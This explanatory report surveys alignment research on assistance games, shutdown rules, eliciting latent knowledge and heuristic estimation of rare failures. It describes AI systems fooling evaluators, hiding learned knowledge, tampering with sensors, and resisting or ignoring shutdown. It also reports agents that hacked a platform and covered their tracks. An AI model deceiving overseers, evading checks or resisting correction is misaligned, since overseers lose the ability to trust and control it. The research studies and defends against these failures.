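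Leike and colleagues also wanted agents to defer to people when the reward model was uncertain, for example on inputs unlike its training data. This resembles the off-switch result, but they cited research on detecting unusual inputs and didn't argue that the agent would gain by deferring. They said the neural networks of the time couldn't estimate their own uncertainty well enough to handle unfamiliar situations reliably. An assistance game has the same problem, because an AI that is wrongly confident has little reason to defer.

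### Why RLHF stayed the standard method

In 2025 Laidlaw and colleagues presented assistance games as an alternative to RLHF, calling them a "poorly studied method for training AI assistants". They described applying assistance games to language models as future work. In autumn 2026 Russell was still proposing his approach as a remedy for the way developers train chatbots. If a major lab had been training its chatbots with assistance games, these researchers would have had good reason to mention it.

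Their remarks are weaker evidence about robots and self-driving cars, since a company could plan around a person's hidden goal without calling this an assistance game. Such a company also might not have got the idea from CHAI. Laidlaw and colleagues say that Fern and others introduced the same kind of game in 2014, calling it a hidden-goal decision problem, and they list small examples going back to 2013.

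Laidlaw and colleagues give two reasons why researchers have largely dismissed assistance games in complex settings. One is that planning takes a lot of computation, because an AI that is unsure of the goal has to weigh each action against many possible goals and consider what it might learn from the person's response. RLHF avoids this by giving the AI a single reward, which ordinary reinforcement learning can maximise.

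CHAI's reply is AssistanceZero, which shows that planning can work even with a large number of possible goals. However, because the researchers designed its Minecraft game partly so that university labs could afford to train agents on it, the result doesn't show what the method would cost for a frontier language model.

The other reason is that an assistance game needs a model of the user, which predicts how a person will respond to whatever the AI does over a whole conversation. RLHF needs people to compare outputs. The simulated users that Laidlaw and colleagues suggest for chatbots would probably need training on real conversations. AI companies have far more of these than a university does, so they are better placed than Laidlaw and colleagues to try the idea.

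Commercial incentives also favour RLHF. Leike and colleagues wanted alignment methods to cost no more and perform no worse than the alternatives, so that nobody would have a reason to build unaligned systems. They aimed for a minimum viable product rather than complete trust. RLHF suited these aims well because, in the 2017 experiments, people needed only three to five seconds for a typical comparison, and developers could use existing training algorithms. To adopt assistance games, a lab would have to build and test simulated users before it knew whether the resulting assistant was any better.

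CHAI's researchers reply that RLHF isn't good enough. They say that a model may learn to fool its judges, and that RLHF usually rewards single replies, which discourages the model from asking a question that would only help later in the conversation. The second problem probably matters more to a company in the short run, since customers notice when an assistant spends an hour on the wrong task. But a company can try to fix it without assistance games, for example by training models to follow written guidance about when to ask.

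### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI publishes such guidance in its Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. In its October 2026 post *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI argues that models now need to understand people's intentions and values as well as their specific instructions. A new subsection of the Model Spec explains how models should use conversations, memories and other evidence to judge what people want, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

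For example, Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that when a person asks for help comparing job offers, the model may consider a priority they mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, if it makes the assumption visible and lets them correct it. An AI in an assistance game might do much the same. The earlier remark would raise the probability that the person values predictable hours, and stating the assumption would be an easy way to check it.

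Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* gives another example. A user asks the model to order chicken pad thai, and an old order confirmation in the user's email mentions a severe peanut allergy. Under the Spec, the model should ask whether to add a note about the allergy. The theory of assistance games leads to a similar answer, since asking takes seconds and a wrong guess could be very harmful.

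The Spec also counts adding the note without asking as bad behaviour, because the model would be passing on private information that the user shared in another setting. It does so even though adding the note might keep the user just as safe. An AI in an assistance game would avoid sharing the information this way only if it had learned that the user cared about it, whereas OpenAI made avoiding it a default that users can override.

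The larger difference concerns what a model should do when it thinks it knows better than the user. The Spec's chain of command determines whose instructions take priority, and a later instruction replaces an earlier one from the same person. If a user tells the model not to let them order sweets on impulse and later asks for a lava cake, the model should check whether they want it despite the earlier instruction, and order it if they do.

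In an assistance game, both instructions are evidence about θ. If the AI became confident enough that, by the user's own standards, the user would be better off without the cake, it would refuse to order it. The Spec warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". Defenders of assistance games could answer that people value making their own choices, so an AI that understood θ would usually order the cake. That may be true, but the user's control would then depend on the AI having learned this correctly.

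None of this shows that OpenAI took the Spec's approach from CHAI. Mowshowitz compared the new text with the previous version and found the two similar in philosophy and practice, so the most obvious source is OpenAI's own earlier work. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* draws a parallel between the Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its models.

### Microsoft's rule on shutdown

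Microsoft's draft code of conduct, published in September 2026, has less in common with CHAI's theory. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026), Microsoft's models must respect attempts to interrupt, correct or shut them down, and neither the businesses that deploy them nor their users can override this. If a model can't finish a task without breaking a rule, it must fail the task, as Digital Trends' *Microsoft’s new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else* explains.

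This requirement doesn't depend on how uncertain the model is. In the off-switch game, an AI that is certain of the person's goal has a reason to ignore a mistaken order to stop, but under Microsoft's code it must stop anyway. The code is therefore closer to Carey's argument that an off switch should work even when the designers' assumptions about the AI are wrong.

But a written rule doesn't itself give a model any incentive to comply. Microsoft will have to instil the rule through training, and a model might learn to follow it only in situations like those it was trained on. Help Net Security reports that the company hasn't yet trained its models on the code and expects a revised version to guide development from 2027. Under the off-switch theorem, an AI does have an incentive, but only if it already has the right kind of goal and uncertainty. Nobody has shown how to train a frontier model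 to have them.

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, cited an incident from July 2026 to explain why AI safety is urgent. About 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and at times tried to cover their tracks, according to The Indian Express' *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control*. OpenAI's updated Spec also tells models to support correction and shutdown. Both companies thus require in writing the behaviour that CHAI's researchers hoped would follow from an AI's uncertainty about its goal.

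### CHAI's researchers at AI companies

CHAI's influence through people is easier to establish. *CHAI Progress Report May 2022* (Russell, 2023) lists four recent doctoral graduates. Michael Dennis went to DeepMind, and the others went to the safety research organisation FAR.ai, Carnegie Mellon University and a postdoctoral post at Berkeley. Dennis's papers in the report are about beating Go programs and how much agents need to know to coordinate, so his move doesn't show that DeepMind was interested in assistance games.

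Two other researchers had closer ties to the theory. Rohin Shah, who joined DeepMind after a doctorate at CHAI, was the lead author of a 2020 paper showing that once researchers fix a model of the person, an assistance game becomes a planning problem for a single agent with hidden information. AssistanceZero builds on that paper. Anca Dragan, a Berkeley professor, co-wrote the original papers on assistance games and the off switch. She became head of AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind in 2024, which put her in an unusually good position to bring the method into a frontier lab.

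Yet AssistanceZero, which Dragan also co-wrote, lists only Berkeley as the affiliation of its eight authors. Its funding included a grant from Open Philanthropy to CHAI and another from the US National Science Foundation. The most advanced demonstration of assistance games so far was therefore a university project, even though one of its authors had a senior post at a lab.

Dragan has also worked on ways for an AI to help people without an assistance game's central calculation. Shallow Review lists a paper she co-wrote on this, *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*. David Krueger has moved in the other direction. He helped write DeepMind's 2018 critique of assistance games while he was an intern there, and he is one of the five names Shallow Review gives for research on them.

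## What is eliciting latent knowledge, and which part of it did companies take up?

In an assistance game, the person knows something that the AI has to find out. ARC's problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) starts from the reverse case, in which a model represents facts that the people checking its work can't see. Researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have worked on versions of this problem. They have mostly measured how well methods work on average, whereas ARC wanted a method that would work however a model reasoned internally.

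### The diamond in the vault

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. Its predictor is a network that takes the current camera footage and a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. People rate some of the predicted videos, and the AI searches for actions whose predicted video they would rate highly. Many of the action sequences are too complicated for people to follow, so people can judge them only by the predicted video.

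A plan can earn a high rating by keeping the diamond safe, but also by letting a thief swap it for a fake or by feeding the camera a false picture. To predict the video reliably in such cases, the predictor must somehow take the swap or the tampering into account, so it already contains the information people need. Christiano and colleagues would rather ask the predictor whether the diamond is still there than add more cameras, because the AI would still be searching for plans that fool every camera.

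To do that, they add a reporter, a second output that reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions in plain language. Developers would train it on simple cases in which people are sure what happened, and hope that it also answers honestly in cases people can't follow. But at least two kinds of reporter would do well in training. A direct translator finds what the predictor represents about the diamond and puts it into words. A human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video and answers with that.

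Suppose people label 10,000 simple cases correctly. Both reporters match every label, so both score 100% and the training score can't distinguish them. Now suppose the AI plays old footage to the camera while a thief carries the diamond out. If asked whether the diamond is in the vault, the direct translator answers no and the human simulator answers yes. Labelling errors would make the human simulator score higher in training. If people got 20 of the 10,000 labels wrong, it would copy the mistakes and still score 100%, while the direct translator would score 99.8%.

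Tampering may be very rare among all possible plans but common among the plans the AI chooses, because the AI is searching for plans that pass the test. Suppose it considers a million plans, of which 10 protect the diamond, 40 only fool the camera, and the rest visibly fail. A human simulator is right about 99.996% of them, but in 40 of the 50 plans it approves, the diamond is gone.

### The search for counterexamples

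ARC's researchers treat the problem as a game. A builder proposes a way to train the reporter, and a breaker describes a possible situation, however unlikely, in which that training could produce a dishonest reporter. The breaker must also show that the reporter's answer is plainly wrong and that the model has the right one, for example because it predicts what the camera will show after a thief swaps the diamond for a fake. The builder's method may use only a little more computation than training the AI without it.

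To make the game concrete, Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor and people both reason with Bayesian networks, which are networks of facts in which the probability of one fact depends on others. The human network might include "the diamond is in the vault", while the predictor's might only cover what occupies each point in space. Christiano and colleagues don't think real networks are this tidy, but a method that fails in the tidy case can't work in every case.

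One proposal is to get better labels by having a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then label the case truthfully. Suppose the camera has a hundred software flaws that a person could discover. The operator exploits flaw 9, but the watchers think to check only flaws 12, 17 and 90. A reporter that copies the watchers gets the case wrong, while a direct translator gets it right.

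The breaker replies with a reporter that simulates an extremely thorough person, who checks all hundred flaws. It matches the labels as well as the direct translator does, but misses an attack that depends on physics no human knows. The builder could have AI assistants discover the physics and teach it to people first. This may require too much computation, because a network can learn to predict something without learning to explain it. For example, training a model to predict how proteins fold may take far less computation than training one that can also explain why they fold that way.

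Other proposals keep the same labels but penalise the human simulator for the way it works. It has to contain a model of how people reason, while a direct translator needs only a dictionary of sorts between the predictor's concepts and human ones. Developers could therefore penalise complicated reporters. But the dictionary may grow with the predictor, while the model of human reasoning stays the same size. Suppose that model takes a billion parameters, and the dictionary takes 100 million for a small predictor and 5 billion for a large one. The penalty would then favour the direct translator for the small predictor, but the human simulator for the large one.

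A cleverer penalty would increase with how much of the predictor's calculation a reporter needs. A direct translator can answer as soon as the predictor has worked out that a theft takes place, whereas a human simulator needs the finished video, because a clue might appear in its last seconds.

Here the breaker imagines a thief who first rigs the camera to keep showing the diamond, and who will steal it only if nobody can find out. Once the camera is rigged, it's settled that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet whether it is. A reporter can therefore finish sooner if it answers yes on finding either that the diamond is safe or that people will think so, which means the penalty rewards the behaviour it was meant to prevent.

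All of the proposals failed, although Christiano and colleagues saw some hope in penalising computing time and checking that a reporter's answers were consistent with each other. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25%. ARC then offered prizes for new ideas. In the first round, it evaluated 30 proposals from 25 people and awarded eight of them a total of $70,000, according to its *ELK First Round Contest Winners*. In *Prizes for ELK proposals*, ARC acknowledged that the failures it was worried about might not occur in practice.

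ARC's researchers no longer pursue most of the approaches in the 2021 report, as they explain in *A bird's eye view of ARC's research*. They kept the problem and the worst-case standard, and turned to heuristic arguments as a way to detect when an unusual mechanism inside the model has produced its answer.

### Looking for truth inside a language model

The first attempts to study the problem in real language models came from outside ARC. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) cite ARC's report and thank Christiano, but they openly depart from the report's standard. They describe ELK as a worst-case theoretical problem and their own as an empirical one, on which researchers could make progress with existing models.

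Their method, contrast-consistent search, needs no labels. The researchers write out a question such as "Are cats mammals?" twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". They run the language model on both versions and record its activations, the numbers computed inside the network. They subtract the average "Yes" activation from each "Yes" activation, and do the same for "No", to remove most of the information about which answer was added. Then they train a probe, a very small classifier that turns activations into a probability that the statement is true.

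If the probe gives probability p₁ to the "Yes" version and p₂ to the "No" version, its training loss is (p₁ − (1 − p₂))² + min(p₁, p₂)². The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second is large when neither probability is close to 0. For example, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 for both gives a loss of 0.25.

Across ten sets of questions and five models that are small by today's standards, the probes were right 71.2% of the time. The models' own answers, adjusted for bias towards one answer, were right 67.2% of the time, and probes trained on correct labels reached 83.7%. Burns and colleagues also filled one model's prompt with wrong answers to mislead it. The accuracy of its own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy rose slightly. This suggested that the model still represented the right answers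 when it wasn't giving them.

A year later, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google showed in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that the loss doesn't single out truth. They proved that for any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it contains the letter q, there is a probe that tracks the property and has zero loss. The probe answers 1 and 0 when the property holds, and 0 and 1 when it doesn't, which makes it perfectly consistent and confident. The proof shows only that these probes exist, so the researchers also ran experiments to see which ones training would find.

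In one experiment, the researchers added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. Many of the probes learned to tell the two words apart, and accuracy on whether the review was positive fell to chance. In another, each prompt included the opinion of an imaginary expert called Alice, and the probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's. The researchers point out that these probes may only have detected whether Alice's word matched the answer at the end. The probes seemed to pick up whatever stood out most in the activations, which might not be the truth.

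Farquhar and colleagues expect later methods to have the same weakness, because a language model can benefit from representing what many different people believe, and a person's beliefs can be as consistent as the truth. Such a representation is close to ARC's human simulator. Their paper is also the lab work closest to ARC's method, since it constructs cases that defeat a proposal. It cites ELK on its first page and thanks Christiano among others. Rohin Shah, who had come to DeepMind from CHAI, is a co-author.

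### Models that err on purpose

No one had yet tested contrast-consistent search on a model trained to give false answers. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) built 96 such models by training eight language models on each of 12 sets of questions. Each model answers correctly when the name "Alice" appears in the prompt and makes a systematic mistake when the name is "Bob". In the addition task, for example, the model learns to accept a sum when the prompt names Bob if the sum's first digit is one too high.

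The researchers, from the nonprofit EleutherAI and the University of Washington, trained probes on Alice's easy questions and tested them on Bob's hard ones. This imitates the situation ARC was worried about, where people can label only easy cases and the model can't be trusted on the others. They measured how often a probe ranks a true statement above a false one. A probe that had learned Bob's mistakes scored 53%, and one that had learned the truth in Alice's prompts scored 87%. The best probe trained on easy questions scored 79%, closing about three-quarters of the gap between those two scores.

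Contrast-consistent search closed 54% of the gap when its probe learned from Alice's easy questions, and only 15% when it learned from all the questions, including Bob's. This was a bad result for the method, because its main attraction is that it needs no labels and so can learn from questions nobody can answer.

Mallen and colleagues say they are extending ARC's approach, but they report average results. Their probes also had an easier task than ARC's reporter. The models had learned the right answers for Alice and the wrong ones for Bob through a small adjustment to their weights, which may have left the truth easy to find. When the researchers retrained all the weights instead, the best probe closed less of the gap.

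### Weak supervisors and strong models

Collin Burns moved from Berkeley to OpenAI, where he and others designed an experiment to study the supervision of superhuman models without needing such a model. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) used a small model in place of the human supervisor. They trained it on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a much stronger model on those imperfect labels. They then compared the strong model with a copy trained on correct labels. If the weak model scores 60%, the strong model 75% and the copy 90%, the strong model has recovered half of the gap between the other two.

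With a GPT-2-level supervisor, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap on standard language tasks. It recovered nearly 80% when the training also encouraged confident predictions. Results were much worse on the data OpenAI used for ChatGPT's reward model, the test closest to RLHF.

ARC's simplest proposal rests on the hope that a model trained on what people can judge will also answer honestly about what they can't, and these experiments measure how far that hope holds. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI cite ELK as a problem posed "under worst case assumptions" and offer their set-up as a general way to study such problems empirically. OpenAI also had its own reason to care about the problem, since RLHF depends on people being able to tell good outputs from bad ones. The citation is therefore evidence that ARC's problem was one influence among several.

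The paper also identifies a difference between its experiment and the real problem that matters a great deal from ARC's point of view. A future model trained on human writing will probably have a detailed representation of how people think, including the mistakes they make. GPT-4 may have had no similar representation of a GPT-2-level model's mistakes, so its supervisor may have been unusually hard to imitate. If so, GPT-4 was less likely to learn the human simulator than a future model with human supervisors would be.

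Labs are still working on this problem. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that AI agents had outperformed human researchers at finding ways to train a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision. This kind of work suits AI agents because every idea gets a score, whereas ARC tests an idea by arguing about whether it would fail in some possible situation.

### A model that labels its own training data

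By 2025 Burns and Jan Leike were both at Anthropic. Leike had helped write both the OpenAI paper and DeepMind's 2018 plan for reward modelling. Burns and Leike co-wrote *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025), which presents contrast-consistent search as an earlier attempt in toy settings. The new method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), has a model label a set of examples and then trains it on its own labels.

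ICM scores a set of labels by how well the model can predict each one from all the others, minus a penalty for contradictions, such as marking two different answers to the same sum as correct. It searches for a high-scoring set, starting with a few random labels, typically eight. At each step it picks an example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability, and repairs any contradictions this causes. It keeps the change if the score rises. Occasionally it also keeps a change that lowers the score, so that it doesn't get stuck with a poor set.

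On tests of common misconceptions and school mathematics, models trained this way did as well as models trained on correct labels. In a third test, the task was to identify which of two blog posts a man had written. ICM reached 80% accuracy, while people given the same task reached 60%. This is good evidence that the method can elicit more than human judgement, because a model that imitated those people perfectly would also have scored about 60%.

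Wen and colleagues then tried ICM on a frontier model. They had the base model of Claude 4 Sonnet mark which answer in each of 5,000 pairs was more helpful, harmless and honest, trained a reward model on these labels, and used it to train an assistant. On average, the assistant matched one trained with Anthropic's production-quality human labels. It did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and coding.

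The judge in that comparison was the reward model Anthropic built for Claude 4 Opus. The test therefore shows that ICM can replace human labels at a company's normal standard of quality. It can't show whether the assistant would tell the truth where the reward model would score a false answer above a true one, and a human simulator could also do well on it.

ICM also fails when the desired answer isn't natural to the model. The researchers invented a user who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, and ICM did no better than chance at predicting which poems the user would like. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) helps explain both ICM's successes and this failure. The most coherent labels are those with the shortest description under the pretrained model, so ICM in effect prefers simple explanations. ARC had considered a similar preference for its reporter, and its objection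 that the true answers aren't guaranteed to be the simplest to describe seems to apply to ICM too.

### Looking for the cases that break a method

In March 2026 Anthropic published tests aimed at such weaknesses. In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier evaluations were too easy. They used data with three challenging features to test methods that use no labels and methods that learn from easy labelled questions. They tested a method related to ICM that needs less compute and often produces labels of similar accuracy.

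The first problem was data in which some other feature stood out more than truth. When the researchers tested the methods on whether political statements were true, most sorted the statements by political leaning instead. The second problem was imbalanced data, such as when a company looking for malicious computer commands has thousands of safe examples and hardly any malicious ones. Methods that didn't use labels did badly on this task even when half the examples were malicious, and often did worse when few or none were.

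The third problem was questions with no correct answer. The researchers mixed mathematical solutions with political opinions, hoping that a good method would be confident only about the mathematics. Many methods were at least as confident about the politics, and one marked every liberal opinion as correct.

Canavan and colleagues tried to do better by combining several probes, or by training one probe on both easy labelled questions and hard unlabelled ones. Both ideas helped in some cases, but no method was reliable on all three problems. They warn that such failures could go undetected. If a company used one of these methods to catch an AI breaking the law in ways people wouldn't notice, it would have no correct labels to check the results against.

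Their approach takes up part of what labs had left out, since it starts from what could go wrong and looks for a method that would still work. But they chose problems they consider realistic, whereas ARC's breaker may use any possible problem. They also excluded the case where an AI deliberately interferes with the method.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) still uses ARC's original distinction between the direct translator and the human simulator to explain its aim. It proposes training a model under evaluators of varying quality, telling it which quality applies, and then asking it in deployment to act as if the evaluator were ideal. ARC's breaker would probably object to this too, because a model could learn to imagine an ever more careful human and still miss what no human could discover.

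### Secrets that researchers plant

Another line of lab research studies whether an auditor can uncover something a model has learned to hide. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) borrowed ARC's phrase for the title of *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*. They trained a model to give hints about a secret word without ever writing it. They could recover the word both by questioning the model and by examining its internal activations.

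A larger study with Anthropic researchers followed in October 2025. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three families of models to use a piece of knowledge while denying that they had it. One model answered as though it knew the user was a woman, but denied knowing this when asked. The most effective elicitation technique was to write the opening words of the model's reply and let the model continue, which often led it to reveal the secret.

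Anthropic has released further tests and tools of this kind, including a collection of 56 models with hidden behaviours and a method for training models to report what they learned in fine-tuning. These are useful because researchers know the right answer and can count how often an auditor finds it. ELK is a harder problem because, in the vault example, nobody outside the model knows the answer, and the reporter may never have learned to give it. A technique that gets a model to reveal information it has learned to deny may not work on a reporter that has only learned to predict human opinion.

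### Use on released models

ICM has come closest to a product. *Unsupervised Elicitation*, by Wen, Ankner and colleagues, describes an assistant that Anthropic trained before the Claude 4 Sonnet experiment. It was based on Claude 3.5 Haiku and trained using ICM and a dataset from the training of Anthropic's released models. Both assistants were experiments, and the researchers don't report using ICM in a released Claude model. OpenAI's researchers called their weak-to-strong methods proofs of concept and didn't recommend deploying them. The failures that Canavan and colleagues found are a good reason for companies to be careful with methods like ICM.

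Companies could use techniques for finding secrets when they audit models before release. In January 2026 Anthropic published a test of whether its pre-release audits could catch a model trained to sabotage the company. But writing the start of a model's reply, one technique for finding secrets, does not obviously draw on ARC's proposals, so using it in an audit would hardly be direct use of ARC's work.

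Companies have therefore taken up the problem but not ARC's solutions. The evidence is best for Google DeepMind, whose researchers present their work as a contribution to ELK. It is more mixed for OpenAI. For Anthropic, the clearest link is through Burns and contrast-consistent search.

Labs can fairly defend dropping the worst-case standard by pointing out that ARC hasn't met it either. Methods that fall short of it can still help. Mallen and colleagues point out that a probe is useful even if it's no more accurate than the model's answers or human experts, as long as it makes different mistakes. A company could use several such checks together and investigate whenever they disagree. This works less well against an AI like the one in the vault, which searches through many plans and may find one of the few that every check gets wrong.

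## How do heuristic arguments predict what a neural network will do?

ARC's heuristic arguments are meant to catch failures too rare to show up in tests. They treat quantities as independent until someone gives a reason why they aren't. In a 2022 paper, ARC's researchers called this starting assumption the presumption of independence.

Mathematicians have long reasoned this way about prime numbers. Near a million, about one number in 14 is prime. If two numbers that differ by 2 were prime independently of each other, both would be prime about one time in 191. But a prime of that size is odd, so the number two above it is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime and raises the estimate to one in 95. Allowing for divisibility by 3 lowers the estimate to one in 127, and allowing for all the larger primes lowers it to about one in 145. Each correction has a reason behind it, and the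 estimate doesn't require counting pairs of primes, though it isn't a proof.

### Why ARC wants to beat sampling

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* begins with a simple plan for making an AI safer. Developers build a detector that returns 1 if the AI's output is catastrophic and 0 if it isn't. They search for kinds of input that lead to catastrophic outputs, and train the AI to stop producing those outputs. To do this they need the detector's average over many inputs, which is the probability of a catastrophe. Developers usually estimate it by sampling, which means running the AI on random inputs and counting the catastrophes. But if a catastrophe happens once in a billion inputs, a million runs will probably find none.

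Suppose the detector returns 1 only when three conditions all hold, each with probability 10⁻⁶, and the structure of the AI and the detector shows that the conditions are independent. The probability of a catastrophe is then 10⁻¹⁸. Observing one by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs, or more than 30 million years at a thousand runs a second. Estimating the three probabilities separately takes about three million runs, or 50 minutes at the same rate.

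The shortcut relies on the three conditions being independent. If a single hidden trigger made them all true at once, the probability could be 10⁻⁶, a trillion times higher than the estimate. Most of ARC's work therefore aims to find the reasons for dependence inside a network automatically. The plan also needs a detector that a cleverer AI can't fool, which ARC's researchers treat as a separate problem.

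ARC doesn't expect people to understand the explanations. A trained network probably contains structure far too complicated for anyone to follow, so an explanation may be as long and unreadable as the network, provided an algorithm can use it to make an accurate estimate. Most other researchers who study the insides of networks want explanations that people can read.

### The matching sampling principle

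Let M_θ be a network with weights θ that takes a random string x of n bits and returns a number. The aim is to estimate E_x[M_θ(x)], the average output over all inputs. For a tolerance ε, sampling averages the network's outputs on 1/ε² random inputs, which gives an expected squared error of ε² × Var_x[M_θ(x)], where Var_x measures how much the output varies from one input to another. If ε is 0.01 and the network returns 0 and 1 equally often, sampling takes 10,000 runs and is typically off by about 0.005.

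The matching sampling principle is ARC's conjecture that an estimator can do at least as well without sampling. In its first version, every type of network has an estimator G, and every set of weights θ has an explanation π whose length is at most proportional to that of θ. For every tolerance ε, three things must hold:

- G runs in time O(Time(M_θ)/ε²), so it takes no longer than sampling, up to a constant factor;
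- (G(θ, π, ε) − E_x[M_θ(x)])² ≤ ε² × Var_x[M_θ(x)], so its error is no larger than sampling's;
- G is mechanistic.

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) explains it as a rule that the estimator must never rely on unobserved behaviour resembling observed behaviour. The rule applies to each part of the network as well as to the whole. It matters for safety because a deceptive AI might behave well on every input that people think to try.

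For example, suppose a network takes 20-bit inputs, and the only available explanation suggests that its average output is 0. Someone runs it on 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would give an estimated average of 1. A mechanistic estimator would return 100 divided by 2²⁰, or about 0.0001, because there is no structural reason to expect the other million or so inputs to behave like those 100. If the network does return 1 on every input, ARC's researchers think that a short explanation for this exists, but the estimator can't return 1 without that explanation.

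ARC's researchers think an estimator can overcome the severe limits this caution seems to impose, because any discrepancy between prediction and truth that is too large to be chance must have a cause in the system's structure. Suppose a circuit takes 100 bits as input, a simple argument predicts an average output of 0.5, and the true average is 0.49. Detecting the difference by sampling takes about 10,000 runs. The cause might be that different parts of the circuit reuse the same inputs, which an explanation could describe.

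Another possibility is that only the first ten bits matter, and the circuit happens to return 1 for 49% of their 1,024 combinations. The explanation then only has to identify the ten bits, and the estimator can try every combination. But an estimator with time for only 512 runs would do only slightly better than sampling. This is why the principle requires an estimator only to match sampling in general. ARC's researchers hope that the same estimator would do far better on trained networks, which have more structure to exploit.

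The first version has a loophole, because π could simply contain the answer. A single number, the true average, would let G meet the bounds on time and error without describing the network at all. ARC's researchers close it by giving the network a second input, c, which they call the context. The explanation must work for contexts chosen at random, so the bound on the error becomes

E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² × E_c[Var_x[M_θ(c, x)]].

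If c has 100 bits, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible questions, each with its own answer. No explanation of reasonable length could list all the answers, so π has to contain information about the network that helps answer most of the questions.

Even this version requires only that an explanation exist. A further version, which ARC calls "train and explain", also requires a way to find it. A training algorithm T turns a random seed s into weights θ. For every such T, there must be an explaining algorithm E that turns the same seed into an explanation π and takes no longer than T, up to a constant factor. The error bound then averages over seeds as well as contexts. In effect, E runs alongside the training and records each piece of structure as it appears. If E took exactly as long as T, producing a model would take twice as much computation.

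G doesn't have to check that π is true. Suppose training tries many random sets of weights and keeps one whose average output is unusually high by luck. E can record this as it happens, but may have no short way to demonstrate it afterwards. The guarantee therefore depends on E observing all of training.

ARC's evidence for the principle is mainly cases where it seems to hold and a lack of convincing counterexamples. The most developed case so far is untrained neural networks.

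### Cumulant propagation in a small network

ARC uses a method called cumulant propagation for these networks. Cumulants are numbers that summarise a probability distribution. The first-order cumulants are the averages. The second-order cumulants are the variances (how widely each quantity spreads) and the covariances (how much two quantities move together). Third-order cumulants describe patterns among three quantities at a time, and so on. In a normal distribution (the bell curve), all cumulants above the second order are zero.

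Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, which are independent and normally distributed with average 0 and variance 1. The method follows the cumulants through it:

1. The first layer computes z₁ = x₁ and z₂ = 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂. Both have average 0 and variance 1. Because they share x₁, their covariance is 0.6.
2. An activation function called ReLU replaces negative values with 0. Each result now has an average of 0.399 and a variance of 0.341, and their covariance is 0.180.
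3. The next neuron subtracts the second result from the first. The difference has an average of 0 and a variance of 0.341 + 0.341 − 2 × 0.180 = 0.322.
4. ReLU acts on the difference to give the output. If the difference were normally distributed, the output would average 0.227.

The true average is 0.178. If the method had ignored the covariance in step 3, it would have calculated a variance of 0.682 and an estimate of 0.329. Including the covariance removes about two-thirds of the error, and the method does this without running the network on any input.

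The rest of the error comes from treating the difference as normally distributed, when it is exactly zero about 35% of the time because ReLU often sets both results to 0. Higher-order cumulants would correct for this. They would matter less in a wide network, where each neuron adds up hundreds of results and the sum is usually much closer to normal.

### The result for wide random networks

In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) turned this method into one that beats sampling. An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a plain network in which every neuron in one layer feeds every neuron in the next. The researchers set the weights at random, as developers do before training starts. Given the weights of one particular network, the method estimates that network's average output over normally distributed inputs.

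A naive version of the method is too inaccurate because it approximates the activation function's effect with a series and drops the later terms. Those terms are small for two different neurons, because the covariance between the neurons shrinks as the network gets wider. But a single neuron's variance doesn't shrink, so the error in estimating it doesn't either. Wu and colleagues fixed this by handling powers of a single neuron's output separately.

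They also found a way to store the higher-order cumulants in less memory. At a width of 256, a full table of third-order cumulants has 256³ entries, or about 17 million. The table is regular enough to compress to a size that grows with the square of the width, and the method can keep it compressed from layer to layer.

For a network of width n and fixed depth, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε² to reach a squared error of about ε². Wu and colleagues proved that their best method takes time proportional to n/ε², which is lower by a factor of n. The proof covers polynomial activation functions and required errors small enough that sampling would need at least on the order of n² runs. It omits constant factors, so it guarantees an advantage only for sufficiently wide networks.

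The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* therefore measures the advantage at realistic sizes, in networks that use ReLU. With four hidden layers and a width of 256, its best methods beat sampling at amounts of computation spanning seven orders of magnitude. In some cases they reached the same error as sampling with under 1/100 of the arithmetic operations.

The advantage was greater for rare events. Sampling with N runs reveals almost nothing about events much rarer than 1/N. With about the same number of operations, the new method sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times lower than 1/N with an error of less than 30%. If N is a million, such an event happens once in 100 million runs.

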